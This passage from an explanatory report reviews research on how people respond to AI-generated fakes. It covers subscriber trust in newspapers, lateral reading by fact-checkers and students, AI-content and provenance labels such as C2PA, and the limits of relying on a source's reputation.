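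Campante and colleagues explain how people can trust a newspaper less and value it more. In their model, AI fakes add an error of Δ to what people learn from an ordinary source, but only αΔ to what they learn from a careful one, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose Δ is 2 and α is 0.25. If a careful newspaper starts with an error of 1 and other sources with an error of 2, the newspaper's error rises to 1.5 and the others' to 4. The newspaper is less reliable than before, but its advantage over the other sources has grown from 1 to 2.5.

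The trial used real behavior and a large sample, but it mostly shows how people who already pay for a newspaper behave. It doesn't show whether someone who gets news from anonymous video channels would start reading one. The quiz also came from the newspaper, which may have reminded subscribers why they paid for it. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no difference in concern or trust between people given the two quizzes.

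The researchers ran a second trial in September 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). With about 100,000 subscribers, it should show more clearly whether the effects are real.

### Leaving the page

Readers who don't recognize a publisher can use lateral reading to find out who is behind it. They open a new tab and search for what others say about the organization instead of studying the website's design or "About" page. Someone who came across the Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, might find reports that it belonged to a network of sites posing as local news. AI can make the page look better without changing those reports.

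Wineburg and McGrew described the technique in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), after watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page and were misled by features such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers left the page almost at once and reached better conclusions in less time.

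Schools can teach lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues studied 499 high school students, some of whom had six 50-minute lessons on it. These students became better at judging online sources than those in similar classes without the lessons. But the students were told to evaluate a source during the test, so the results don't show how often they would do so while scrolling.

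Searching for a claim instead of its publisher can backfire. Aslett and colleagues found in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024) that people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, especially when the search led them to unreliable sites. AI-run news sites could make this worse by repeating the same claim in many places. Asking a chatbot instead isn't safe either, since ChatGPT cited the network behind the Kalamazoo Beacon as a source.

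### Labels that show where content came from

Provenance labels are meant to save people this work by showing where content came from or how it was made, for example that a picture was generated by AI. China has required labels on AI content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement, particularly for deepfakes.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested such labels with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and judged whether the events shown had really happened. Two groups saw a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", on three of the six AI images. Both labels lowered belief in the labeled images by about 0.27 standard deviations.

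The labels also slightly raised belief in unlabeled images, by about a fifth as much as they lowered belief in labeled ones. This helps when the unlabeled image is real but does harm when it is fake. At these rates, five unlabeled fakes would together gain about as much belief as one labeled fake lost. This is only a rough guide, because the effect on unlabeled images would probably shrink if labels were rarer. Still, a platform that fails to label most AI images could make some of the unlabeled ones more convincing.

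Other labels are used to authenticate real content. The C2PA standard lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Changing the file later without updating the record makes the signature invalid. But taking a screenshot or uploading the file to another platform can remove the record, and most authentic pictures never had one, so a missing record is weak evidence that a picture is fake. Even a valid record doesn't show that the caption is true.

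A label also helps only if people notice it and believe it. The agency credit in Adena and colleagues' experiment barely reduced mistaken suspicion of the real photograph, perhaps because many readers ignored it.

### When a good name misleads

Reputation is a useful cue on average. Pfänder and Altay cite research from the US and Europe in which the public's trust in news outlets closely matched fact-checkers' ratings. But seeing a source's name may not be enough to improve people's judgment. Their meta-analysis found that people were no better at telling true news from false in studies that showed the source than in studies that didn't. This is weak evidence because the studies also differed in other ways.

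Relying on reputation also favors established names. A careful new website has few past readers and little coverage, so lateral reading may turn up as little about it as about a site someone invented last week. In an extension of Campante and colleagues' model, misinformation lets trusted outlets charge more while others have to charge less. Individuals without a reputation may also be at a disadvantage. On Freelancer.com, employers relied slightly more on past reviews once AI made applications less informative, which makes it harder for people to get a first job.

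A good reputation can also outlast the work that earned it, as it did at the news sites that Brown Brothers Media bought. A cloned voice can similarly exploit a listener's trust in a relative. The listener can hang up and call the relative on a known number, which works however good the clone is.

### Who does what, and for how long

The evidence for each response comes from different people in different situations, and most of it covers a short period.

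| Response | Who showed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Not suspecting AI | US adults reading personal messages | Found twice, seven months apart |
| Doubting true claims | People in the US and Poland who had just seen warnings or fact-checks | Gone within a week in the US |
| Visiting a trusted newspaper more | Its heaviest readers | A few days |
| Keeping a subscription | Existing subscribers | At least five months |

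For everyday messages, the best-supported answer is that people carry on as before. General doubt does occur, but it is usually small and seems to depend on a recent reminder. Doubt might build up if reminders keep coming, as they now do in the news, but a single-session experiment can't show that.

Turning to the source has the most promising results, mainly for people who already have a source they trust. People without one would have to learn to check, and the best evidence that they can comes from school lessons. Researchers could test whether the habit lasts by recording what students do on their own devices months later, without asking them to check anything.
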